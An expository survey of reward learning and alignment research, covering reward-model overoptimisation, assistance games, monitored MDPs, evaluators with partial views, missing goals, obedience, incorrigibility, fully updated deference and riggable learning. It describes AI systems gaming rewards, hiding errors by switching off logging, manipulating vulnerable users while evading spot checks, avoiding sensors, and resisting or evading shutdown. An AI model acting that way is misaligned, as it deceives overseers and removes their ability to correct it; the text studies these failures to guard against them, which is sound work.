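A reward model can be accurate on typical answers and badly wrong on rare ones, and training can make the rare ones common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant initially chooses among three answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. If this feature is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

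The policy that solves the maximisation above gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/λ). A smaller λ weakens the penalty and so strengthens the optimisation.

| λ | Probability of the third answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.495 | 0.794 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.559 | 0.780 |
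| 0.02 | 86% | 0.626 | 0.471 |

At first, the score rises mainly because the first answer replaces the second, which is a real improvement. Once the second answer has almost gone, the score can rise further only if the third replaces the first. The score never falls, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported this pattern in language models in 2023, using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they found that optimising against a weaker reward model can eventually lower the gold score, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, a system writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score from the weaker model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the gap between the two scores grows predictably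 as optimisation gets stronger.

A reward model can be imperfect without producing this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on other patterns that can occur, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

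Errors in a reward model matter most when they change which answers get the top scores. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that rank part of the range backwards. Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a reward model reverses the worst tenth, a system that always picks the top-scoring answer still gets the best one. If the model reverses the best tenth, the system gets an answer of quality 0.9. This loss is modest because every answer near the top is good. The loss is much larger in the three-answer example because a bad answer scores highest.

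Early in training, a model's reward can rise while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, out of 476, the model's average training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also gained citations and legal jargon, and were on average 86 words longer. The logged divergence from the original model was still below 0.01 at step 45, so a small value of the KL penalty does not guarantee that quality has held up.

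*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simpler failure. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies, and the training run collapsed. The paper proposes adjusting the reward model throughout training, using the policy's internal activations, so that the policy cannot keep exploiting a fixed pattern.

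Developers can also refit the reward model to new human judgements of the trained policy's answers. In the three-answer example, this would expose the third answer as soon as it became common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated refitting slowed over-optimisation, but each round improved performance less than the one before.

### Learning the goal while acting

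Refitting lets the developers learn more, but the assistant still treats its current reward model as final while it acts. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argue for a single policy that both learns the goal and pursues it, as in an assistance game. They treat reward learning as the special case of assistance in which all communication comes before any action. Removing this restriction cannot lower the best achievable result, because a single policy can still choose to communicate first. They describe three things that only a single policy can do, all of which apply to the rescue robot.

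A robot that can question its operator during a task can ask only the questions that turn out to matter. Suppose ten complications might arise during a rescue, each with probability 5%, and the robot would need the operator's instructions for each one. It must ask ten questions if it has to learn the reward function before setting out, but an average of only half a question per rescue if it can ask when a complication arises.

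A robot that must settle its goal before acting can lose time waiting for feedback. Suppose a rescue robot is five steps from a victim, and its operator will be too busy to answer it for the next five steps. The robot has to reach the victim whether she wants first aid or a stretcher. If it must settle the goal first, it waits for five steps and then walks for five. A robot that can learn while acting takes half the time, because it walks while the operator is busy and arrives just as she becomes free to answer.

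The robot can also learn from what people do later. If the operator starts clearing a path for a stretcher while the robot is on its way, that is good evidence of what she meant. A robot with a fixed reward function cannot use this evidence.

Some of these benefits are possible without abandoning RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues note that people giving feedback in RLHF usually compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. They therefore judge a clarifying question against an attempted answer without seeing what the question would have led to. If they compared finished conversations instead, a question that led to a better answer could receive a higher reward. This would take more of their time, and the training algorithm would have to assign credit among many messages.

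### Two objections to assistance

**Planning under uncertainty about the reward is hard.** An assistance game requires solving a POMDP, while RLHF requires planning for only one reward function. But approximate solutions can be useful, as the building assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues was, and most of the computation seems to be needed during training. When they switched off the search program after training and let the neural network choose moves alone, the assistant built as much of the house as it had with search.

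Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own moves, to make learning easier for the standard PPO algorithm. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by preventing the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Assistance games and RLHF both depend on a model of the person. RLHF fits its reward model using a formula for how people choose, and that formula only has to predict a choice between two finished answers. An assistance game also needs to predict how someone will react to anything the assistant might do.

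A plausible model of human behaviour can be far off. In the building experiments, real people working alone completed 25% of a house in three minutes, while simulated people who maximised reward completed about 80%. Laidlaw and colleagues' best models matched the real pace and needed only 18 recorded sessions. But building a known house is a narrow task, and people asking a general-purpose assistant for help can react in far more ways.

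Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how language models might fill this gap in future work. One model would play a person with a written task, the assistant would converse with it without seeing the task, and another model would judge whether the task had been completed. Even good results in this game would not prove that the trained network tracks its uncertainty in the way the theory describes, because it might have learned habits, such as asking a question at the start, that work only for the simulated people it was trained with.

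### When the agent sees its reward only sometimes

Human judgement is expensive, so an agent may have to decide when to use it. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but having doctors evaluate each additional patient costs £5,000. If 200 patients have shown almost no difference between two treatments, the agent has to decide whether another evaluation is worth the money.

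Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, define the general problem. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also whether to pay a fixed cost c to see the reward. Its aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(r_t - c\,q_t\big)\Big]$$

where q_t is 1 if it pays to look at step t and 0 if it doesn't. Rewards that it never sees still count.

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms, as on a slot machine, for 11 rounds, and sees the reward only if it looks. The known arm gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The unknown arm gives either 1 every time, with probability 0.4, or 0 every time. If the agent never looks, it learns nothing from pulling the unknown arm, so it should always pull the known arm, for a total reward of 5.5.

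If it pulls the unknown arm in the first round and looks, it can use what it learns in the other ten:

$$0.4 \times 11 + 0.6 \times (0 + 10 \times 0.5) = 7.4$$

The look is therefore worth 7.4 − 5.5 = 1.9, and the agent should take it if c is lower than that. With n rounds left, the look is worth 0.2n − 0.3. If c is 1, the look is worthwhile with seven rounds left but not with six. Each round of delay reduces its value by 0.2, so the agent should look immediately or not at all. Krueger and colleagues make the same argument for any number of looks. An agent that doesn't look starts the next round with the same information and less time to use it, so the best strategy is to do all the looking first.

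When the payments are random, one look rarely changes which arm seems better. An agent that considers one look at a time will therefore stop looking too soon, like the corridor robot that rejects the first of two useful sensor readings. Paying to look also makes the problem harder in the worst case, because an agent needs many observations to distinguish two nearly equal arms, and each one costs c. In an ordinary slot-machine problem, each pull of the worse arm loses only the small difference between the two. The worst-case loss over n rounds grows like n^(2/3) instead of √n. Ignoring constants, that is about 464 instead of 100 over 10,000 rounds.

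In problems with many states, an agent that is penalized for each reward it observes should observe only those that could change its policy. Schulze and Evans describe a single path that splits at the end. The agent will collect the rewards along the path whatever it does, so it should observe only those at the fork. If the path splits at the start, every reward beyond the fork could affect the agent's choice, and all of them may be worth observing.

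Many standard exploration methods fail in these problems. Optimistic methods try uncertain actions by assuming they are as good as they plausibly could be. Thompson sampling picks one possible environment at random from the agent's belief and acts as if it were the true one. Schulze and Evans point out that both methods plan as if the rewards were already known. Observing the rewards has no value under that assumption, so neither method ever gives up reward to observe them. Schulze and Evans instead include the agent's belief about the rewards in the state and simulate what the agent would do after each possible observation.

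### When something else controls what the agent sees

An agent that accepts a penalty to see its reward may still not see it, because a sensor may be broken or a supervisor may have gone home. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The environment produces a reward at every step, but the monitor determines whether the agent sees a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "no reward shown". The agent tries to maximise the sum of the environment's rewards, seen or unseen, and the monitor's rewards, which are often negative because supervision uses resources.

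In their example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. Nobody complains, but the spill is still bad. The robot should not read silence as approval. It also should not avoid its owner or break the sensors to escape criticism, though an agent that simply maximised the rewards it saw would have a reason to do both.

Whether the robot can learn its task depends on which reward functions it can never tell apart. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, distinguish these cases:

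- A problem is solvable if some policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart.
- It is unsolvable if no policy is, so the agent can never know whether its own policy is optimal.
- It is hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of them. This happens, for example, when the agent never sees any reward.

The rescue robot's problem is hopeless in this sense if nobody ever comments on its attempts to "make the victim safe", because it could not learn what the operator meant through more practice. It can still act sensibly if it starts with a good prior, such as a 70% belief that the operator wants the victim carried out, but that prior has to come from a source other than its rewards.

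*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent facing an unsolvable problem assume the worst about any reward it can never see. Suppose one door leads to gold, another leads to a snake, and nobody can ever observe what is behind a third. The agent chooses the gold, even though the third door might hide something better.

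An agent has difficulty telling a reward that is impossible to see from one that is only rarely seen. It will never find out which it faces if it assumes the worst too early, but it also needs to stop looking at some point or it will search forever. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues uses some episodes to try to see rewards that it has not yet seen, and makes these episodes rarer over time. In the rest, it follows the policy that looks best when it assumes that the unseen rewards are as low as possible.

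In one test, an agent crossed a grid to reach treasure worth a reward of 1. It could switch on a monitor to see its rewards, for a penalty of 0.2 per step. The monitor never showed the reward of −10 in some cells, and in the others it showed the reward only 5% of the time. The new algorithm learned to avoid the −10 cells and reach the treasure. An earlier algorithm kept visiting those cells because its random initial estimates of their value never changed. Giving the new algorithm a correct description of the monitor reduced the steps it needed by about 30%. Across 48 benchmark problems, the new algorithm did better than the earlier one in 43 and about equally well in 5.

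The hidden cells in this test were as bad as possible, which suits a pessimistic agent. If they had held more treasure, the same caution would have kept the agent away from it.

### Extending a reward to places nobody checks

A reward model can make some otherwise unsolvable problems solvable, because it can generalise from rewards the agent has seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one.

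In the first test, the robot could ask to be monitored, with a penalty of 0.2 each time. A robot with a reward model soon learned the task and stopped asking, because the model let it estimate the value of its work even when nobody was checking. A robot that recorded missing rewards as zero asked at every step, and one that ignored unmonitored steps kept asking whenever it watered.

They then monitored only the left half of the room. Strictly, this problem is unsolvable, because nothing the robot sees rules out different rewards on the right. But the robot watered plants about equally well on both sides, because the plants looked the same and had the same needs.

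The same generalisation failed when the unmonitored half also contained cacti, which the robot should not water. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although they looked different to its sensors. A reward model in RLHF can fail in the same way whenever a policy starts producing answers unlike those people compared.

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models instead of one, which preserves some of the uncertainty that the standard procedure discards. The models largely agree about familiar plants but can disagree about new ones. In the most cautious version, the robot repeatedly drew ten models at random and improved its policy using the one that gave it the lowest reward. With a single reward model, the robot watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious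 robot did so about a fifth as often, and it watered ordinary plants more often. If the unfamiliar plants had needed water, though, the cautious robot would have let them dry out and never learned of its mistake.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the real reward or nothing. A person who sees only part of what an assistant did may approve of a failure. More comparisons won't correct this, because the reward model is supposed to predict her approval and may predict it perfectly.

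The assistant that installs software succeeds half the time. Suppose the evaluator sees only the screen. She is used to assistants that leave error logging on, so she rates a clean screen 1 and an error message 0. If the assistant leaves logging on, its average rating is 0.5. If it turns logging off, the screen is always clean and its rating is always 1, although its installations still fail half the time. A policy trained on these ratings will learn to turn logging off.

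The limited view is not enough by itself to cause this. If the evaluator knew that logging was off, she would rate a clean screen 0.5, and hiding the errors would gain nothing. In general, if o is what she sees and R is the true reward, and she knows how the assistant behaves, her average rating is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid o, \pi]\,\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$$

which is the true average. The trouble comes from training, which changes the policy π while her expectations still fit the old one. Kaelbling and colleagues defended rewards based on beliefs on the grounds that the beliefs come from a correct model of the world. Here, optimisation itself can make a correct model wrong.

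*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves conditions under which RLHF with such evaluators leads to two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes its performance look better than it is, for example by hiding errors. In overjustification, it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, for example by spending time on a detailed log that the person doesn't need. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studies language models trained on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the others, so spot checks of ordinary conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

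Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the person's actual goal and not on her rating. That is true of the game as defined, but during training something has to calculate the reward. In their proposal for language models, a judge that reads the task description does this. The judge can give the assistant a low reward even if the assistant fools the simulated person, but a judge that sees only the conversation can also be fooled by a clean screen. For programming tasks, they suggest using tests that the simulated person cannot see, so that the assistant gains by fixing bugs she would have missed. This works better because the tests run the software, although the assistant still has no incentive to fix a fault that none of them covers.

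## When the true goal is not among the candidates

Every model so far gives the true goal some probability at the start. The corridor robot may not know whether the victim is in room A or room B, but the victim is always in one of them. Now suppose the victim has crawled into a stairwell that isn't on the robot's map, and that each search of a room has a 10% chance of missing a victim who is there.

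If the rooms start out equally likely, an unsuccessful search of A lowers its probability from 50% to about 9%, and an unsuccessful search of B brings it back to 50%. Every round therefore starts from the same belief, and the search never ends. Even a robot that is free to give up will keep searching. If a rescue earns a reward of 20 and walking to the other room carries a penalty of 3, the first search of every round seems to have a 45% chance of success, for an expected reward of 9, which exceeds the penalty.

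If the victim were in one of the rooms, a full round would find nobody one time in ten, and six rounds in a row would find nobody one time in a million. Such low probabilities are a warning that the victim may be in none of the rooms, but the robot's belief doesn't reflect it. They appear in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which only rescales the rooms' probabilities so that they sum to 1. If all the rooms fit the evidence equally badly, the belief doesn't change.

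The simplest repair is to reserve a little probability, say 1%, for "elsewhere".

| Rounds without success | Room A | Room B | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 91% |

After three rounds, another search has an expected benefit of only 0.8, so the robot gives up. The exact size of the reserve matters little, since the robot would give up only two rounds later if the reserve were 0.01% instead of 1%.

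The reserve hypothesis gives the robot a reason to stop searching A and B, but no other place to search. "Elsewhere" has no position on the map, so the robot cannot plan a route to it or identify a state where the remaining cost is zero. The robot can only take actions that don't require a description of the goal, such as stopping, calling the operator or extending its map.

The hypothesis also has to assign a probability to each observation. That is easy in the corridor, because a victim who is elsewhere is certainly not in A or B. It is much harder when the evidence is a person's behaviour, since nobody can predict how someone with an unimagined goal will act.

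### Noticing that nothing fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, deal with this by making the person's apparent reliability a second unknown. Their robot assumes that she chooses an input u with probability

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(u)}$$

where C_θ(u) is the cost of that input if her goal is θ. Here a larger β means fewer mistakes, the reverse of its meaning in the off-switch game. The robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β. If some goal explains her behaviour well, the likely values of β are high. If none does, β falls towards zero, and she looks like someone acting at random.

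Suppose the paramedic can go left towards A, right towards B, or upstairs at each of several junctions. The robot expects her to take the direction towards her goal 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. It also starts with a 1% probability that she is inexplicable, in which case it expects her to take each direction a third of the time. If she keeps going upstairs, the probability that she is inexplicable rises to 31% after two junctions, 75% after three and 95% after four. Rooms A and B remain equally likely throughout.

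Bobu and colleagues applied the idea to a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's model of what people might want included the cup's distance from the table, but not keeping the cup upright. When a person pushed the arm to straighten the cup, a standard learning method treated the push as a correction to the distance, and the arm began to oscillate. The new method compared the push with the smallest one that would have changed the distance by the same amount. Because a mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower a cup, the method inferred that the person was probably correcting something else, and it barely changed the robot's plan. The robot still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

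A missing goal can also go unnoticed. If the paramedic is fetching a fire extinguisher from beside room A, every step she takes fits the hypothesis that she is going to A. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake a missing goal for slight noise, especially when its set of hypotheses can explain almost anything.

Most research on goal recognition, which infers where an agent is heading from its movements, still assumes a complete list of candidates. *GRAIL* (2026) calls this the standard formulation and names novelty detection as one of the tools needed for an open list. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) removed the true goal from the candidate list in 200 simulated episodes, leaving three wrong candidates. One existing method ended every episode with full confidence in a wrong goal. Their method, which learns how agents typically move towards each goal, averaged 80% confidence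 in its top candidate. It reached 90% in only 3% of episodes, compared with 38% for another common method.

This is an improvement, but 80% is still high confidence in a wrong answer. Low confidence can also occur when the true goal is among the candidates. When Anschel and Keren kept the true goals and added two irrelevant ones, average confidence in the top candidate was 63%, although that figure seems to cover whole episodes, not just their final steps.

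Knowing which candidates the evidence has failed to separate is a different skill from noticing that the true goal is not among them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that detects which features its demonstrations have left underspecified and asks for new demonstrations of those features. This works for features already in the robot's model, but it would not lead a robot with no measure of tilt to ask about keeping a cup upright.

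### Proposing new goals

Language models can now suggest candidates that no designer listed. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines open-universe assistance games, in which the hidden goal is a changing set of statements in ordinary language. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later add "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy". The paper's program uses a language model to propose goals, drop unlikely ones, and compare the rest in pairs.

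The ranking step was tested separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included the right answer, pairwise comparison always ranked it first. When the program had to generate its own candidates, accuracy fell to 33%. Answering directly from the full text scored 37%, so the comparisons did not improve accuracy when the right answer was likely to be missing from the candidates.

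Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built a robot arm that proposes new goals while a person steers it. After the person opens an oven, for example, "put food in the oven" may join the list. The robot samples suggestions from a language model until the estimated coverage

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

reaches 95%, where n is the number of suggestions so far and f₁ is the number of goals suggested exactly once. With 40 suggestions, two of which appeared only once, it would stop. But this estimates how often the language model would repeat itself. It does not estimate the chance that the person's goal is on the list.

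A separate check covers that case. The robot compares the person's joystick movement with the movement it would make toward each candidate goal. If the person is steering more than 90 degrees away from all of these movements, the robot leaves them in full control. This is a sensible use of a reserve hypothesis because the person has a plan of their own. But the check becomes weaker as the list of candidates grows. If two candidates lie in opposite directions, the check can never detect a missing goal, because every movement is within 90 degrees of at least one of them.

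In a study with 12 people, 11 preferred this system to the alternatives, which included steering without help. When the robot had no stored skills for a task, the reserve hypothesis provided no plan, so participants had to do all the work the first time. The robot then wrote new skills based on what they had done, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded.

### When a wrong model leads to disobedience

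A robot that misunderstands what people want may also misjudge when to follow their orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who sometimes gives mistaken orders and a robot that infers her preferences from her orders and may disobey them.

When the robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it still outperformed one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

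"Should Robots be Obedient?" proposes a test for missing features. Suppose one action scores −1 on every feature the robot knows, a second scores 0 and a third scores 1. No way of weighting the features makes the second action the single best choice. If a person orders it anyway, she has either made a mistake or cares about something the robot has left out. During a trial period, the robot follows every order and checks how often it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence. If its choices differ from the orders too often, it obeys permanently. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

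*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this test would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the person orders the good one, the robot's prediction counts as correct and it passes the test. Once it is free to act, it performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders forever.

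Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about θ and assigns it the correct probabilities, but it prefers the risky action under both values, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice.

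In 5% of cases, the robot has the faulty formula and θ is 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person advises. Letting her order a shutdown before the loss occurs doesn't help, because the faulty formula gives the robot no reason to comply. If the program forces the robot to comply, she can achieve an average of 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the place where the order takes effect.

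Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't easily solve the problem. A large reward also makes a robot that is working properly shut down. If the reward exactly replaces what the robot would have received otherwise, a slight benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the robot avoid it, and a slight disadvantage is enough to make it accept shutdown. Carey would instead build a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the program contains serious errors.

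### An agent that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, a robot defers to a person because the person's decision carries information about what the robot's action is worth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked what happens when the robot has nothing more to learn. It raised this problem, called *fully updated deference*, as an objection to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts the dispute.

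1. The agent maximises the expected value of a reward function it is unsure about, and it defers to people only because their decisions are evidence about that function.
2. It can get such evidence in other ways, for instance by observing people without obeying them.
3. Once it has gathered all the useful evidence, a person's decision tells it nothing new. It averages over any uncertainty that remains and acts as though it had a single fixed reward function.
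4. That function differs from what people want, because the truth was not among the candidates or because the agent interpreted the evidence wrongly.
5. The agent therefore expects a better result, by its own standard, from continuing than from letting people switch it off.
6. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, so that it can finish learning and then act.

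The essay's example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, so it has a reason to consult people. But all its candidate goals involve making paperclips, and no answer about colour will make it reconsider that.

Rejecting the fourth premise is a good reply if the agent has a correct prior. When the true goal is among the candidates and the agent reads the evidence correctly, it ends up wanting what people want, so it no longer matters whether it defers. But the reply does not apply when the designers have made a mistake, which is when people most need an off switch.

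A reserve hypothesis, that the true goal is not among the candidates, can help because the robot can stop without a plan for achieving that goal. Suppose a rescue robot considers only carrying the victim and giving first aid, while the operator actually wants it to leave the victim for a specialist team. The robot has learned that she prefers carrying to first aid, so it starts to lift the victim, and she orders it to stop. It thinks carrying is worth 1 and people wrongly order a stop 1% of the time. Since stopping is not the best choice under either candidate, the robot treats the order as a mistake and continues.

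Now suppose the robot gives "something else" a probability of 1%, and that in this case carrying would be worth −5 and she would order a stop 99% of the time. Her order raises the probability of "something else" to 50%, which makes the value of carrying ½ × 1 − ½ × 5 = −2, so the robot stops.

More learning can remove this protection. If the robot has watched her in many ordinary rescues where its two candidates explained everything she did, the probability of "something else" may have fallen to 0.001%. Her order then raises it to only about 0.1%, and the robot continues. The earlier evidence was accurate, but it came from situations where the missing consideration never arose.

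If a designer tried to block the second premise by making the agent believe that no observation can teach it more about its goal, the agent would also have no reason to heed a stop order, since that is an observation too. The third premise is weaker if people's wishes keep changing, because the agent may then learn something from each new order. But the original problem remains if the agent thinks it can predict the changes. The sixth premise matters less for an agent that plans only for its present task.

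Another approach does not rely on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to alter any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates, whether or not the original goal matches what people want. This avoids the fourth premise. But the method relies on the original goal to make the agent keep people informed enough to know when a shutdown is needed, and a faulty goal may not do that.

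The online forum question *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning people's true utility function the easy step, because even a permanently misaligned agent would want to know it for its own purposes. That is plausible for an agent that already has a definition of what it is trying to learn, but the definition is the difficult part.

### Influencing the answer

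The models so far also assume that the agent's actions cannot change its true goal. But the goal a system learns may depend on whom it asks and how. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) gave an early account of agents that select their own future values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The first parent's answer is final. The reward is 10 for succeeding as a banker and 1 for succeeding as a doctor.

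If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the answer by choosing which parent to ask. The child asks the mother, even if doing so incurs a penalty of 1 under both reward functions and asking the father would have been better under either one.

Armstrong and colleagues define two safeguards. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function R depends only on facts about the environment μ, so that the agent's history h matters only as evidence about those facts:

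$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

A robot with a belief about where a stationary victim lies satisfies this condition automatically. A weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, meaning that no policy changes the average reward function the agent expects to learn. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays and whether it is rewarded for a white win or a black win. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards assigned to heads and tails, but not the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap so that it is rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

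They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the parents, some money and a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The standard agent adopted the first answer it heard. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her, and they counted this as the correct goal in their table.

| The parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
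|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it can predict | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown but identical | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but it treats both careers as equally likely to be right until it asks. By its own measure, it does better if it never asks.

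The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to pursue the goal that people would have written down an hour from now if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from that about what they would have written. But the designer must specify in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

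Rewarding an agent for satisfying goals can be a problem when the agent can add goals during a task. In an open-universe assistance game, the reward is the number of active goals the agent has satisfied. Ma and colleagues' program doesn't optimise that number directly, but an agent that did would have a reason to persuade people to want many things that are easy to provide.

### Goals that the model cannot express

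Some goals are missing from the candidates because the agent's model of the world has no concepts for stating them. John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that people care about things they infer and never observe directly. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in a remote country. If the pictures don't draw attention to the genocide, she may rank the two worlds equally, although she would much prefer the one without it. *the pointers problem distilled* concludes that an AI guided only by such rankings would optimise people's estimates of what they value. Strong optimisation widens the gap between those estimates and what people actually value, as it does with an imperfect reward model.

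A follow-up post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, warns that people use the name for several related issues. One of them shows clearly what a prior cannot do. Let φ(w) be the state that the agent's model assigns to a situation w in the real world. Every reward function it can consider is a function of φ(w). If people value two situations differently, but the model gives both the same state, then

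$$R^*(w_1) \neq R^*(w_2) \quad\text{while}\quad \varphi(w_1) = \varphi(w_2)$$

and no candidate can match their true reward R\*, even if the prior covers every reward function on the model's states.

Suppose again that carrying a victim is worth 1, except for the 40% with a spinal injury, for whom it is worth −2. A robot whose model has no variable for injuries can learn only the average, −0.2, so it will never carry anyone. A robot that could tell the cases apart would earn 0.6 per rescue. The first robot sees the operator order it to carry one victim and forbid it to carry another who looks identical. It may well conclude that she often makes mistakes and give her orders less weight.

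A wider prior therefore helps when the model can already express the missing goal, such as a third room or an extra feature. Even then, it can reduce accuracy. Adding six irrelevant goals lowered the accuracy of Anschel and Keren's method from 93% to 75%. Having many candidates also doesn't guarantee that the true goal is among them. Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant considers over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, but none that need an eleventh type of block.

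Adding the missing concept to the model forces the agent to restate its old goal in new terms, a further difficulty sometimes called an ontological crisis. Suppose the robot's goal is to deliver a kit to room A, and a better map shows that "room A" is two rooms with a wall between them. The old goal could now mean the first room, the second, or either. Once somebody has listed these options, the robot can treat them as candidates and plan as before. But it cannot learn from exploring the building which one the operator meant, and she may never have considered the question.
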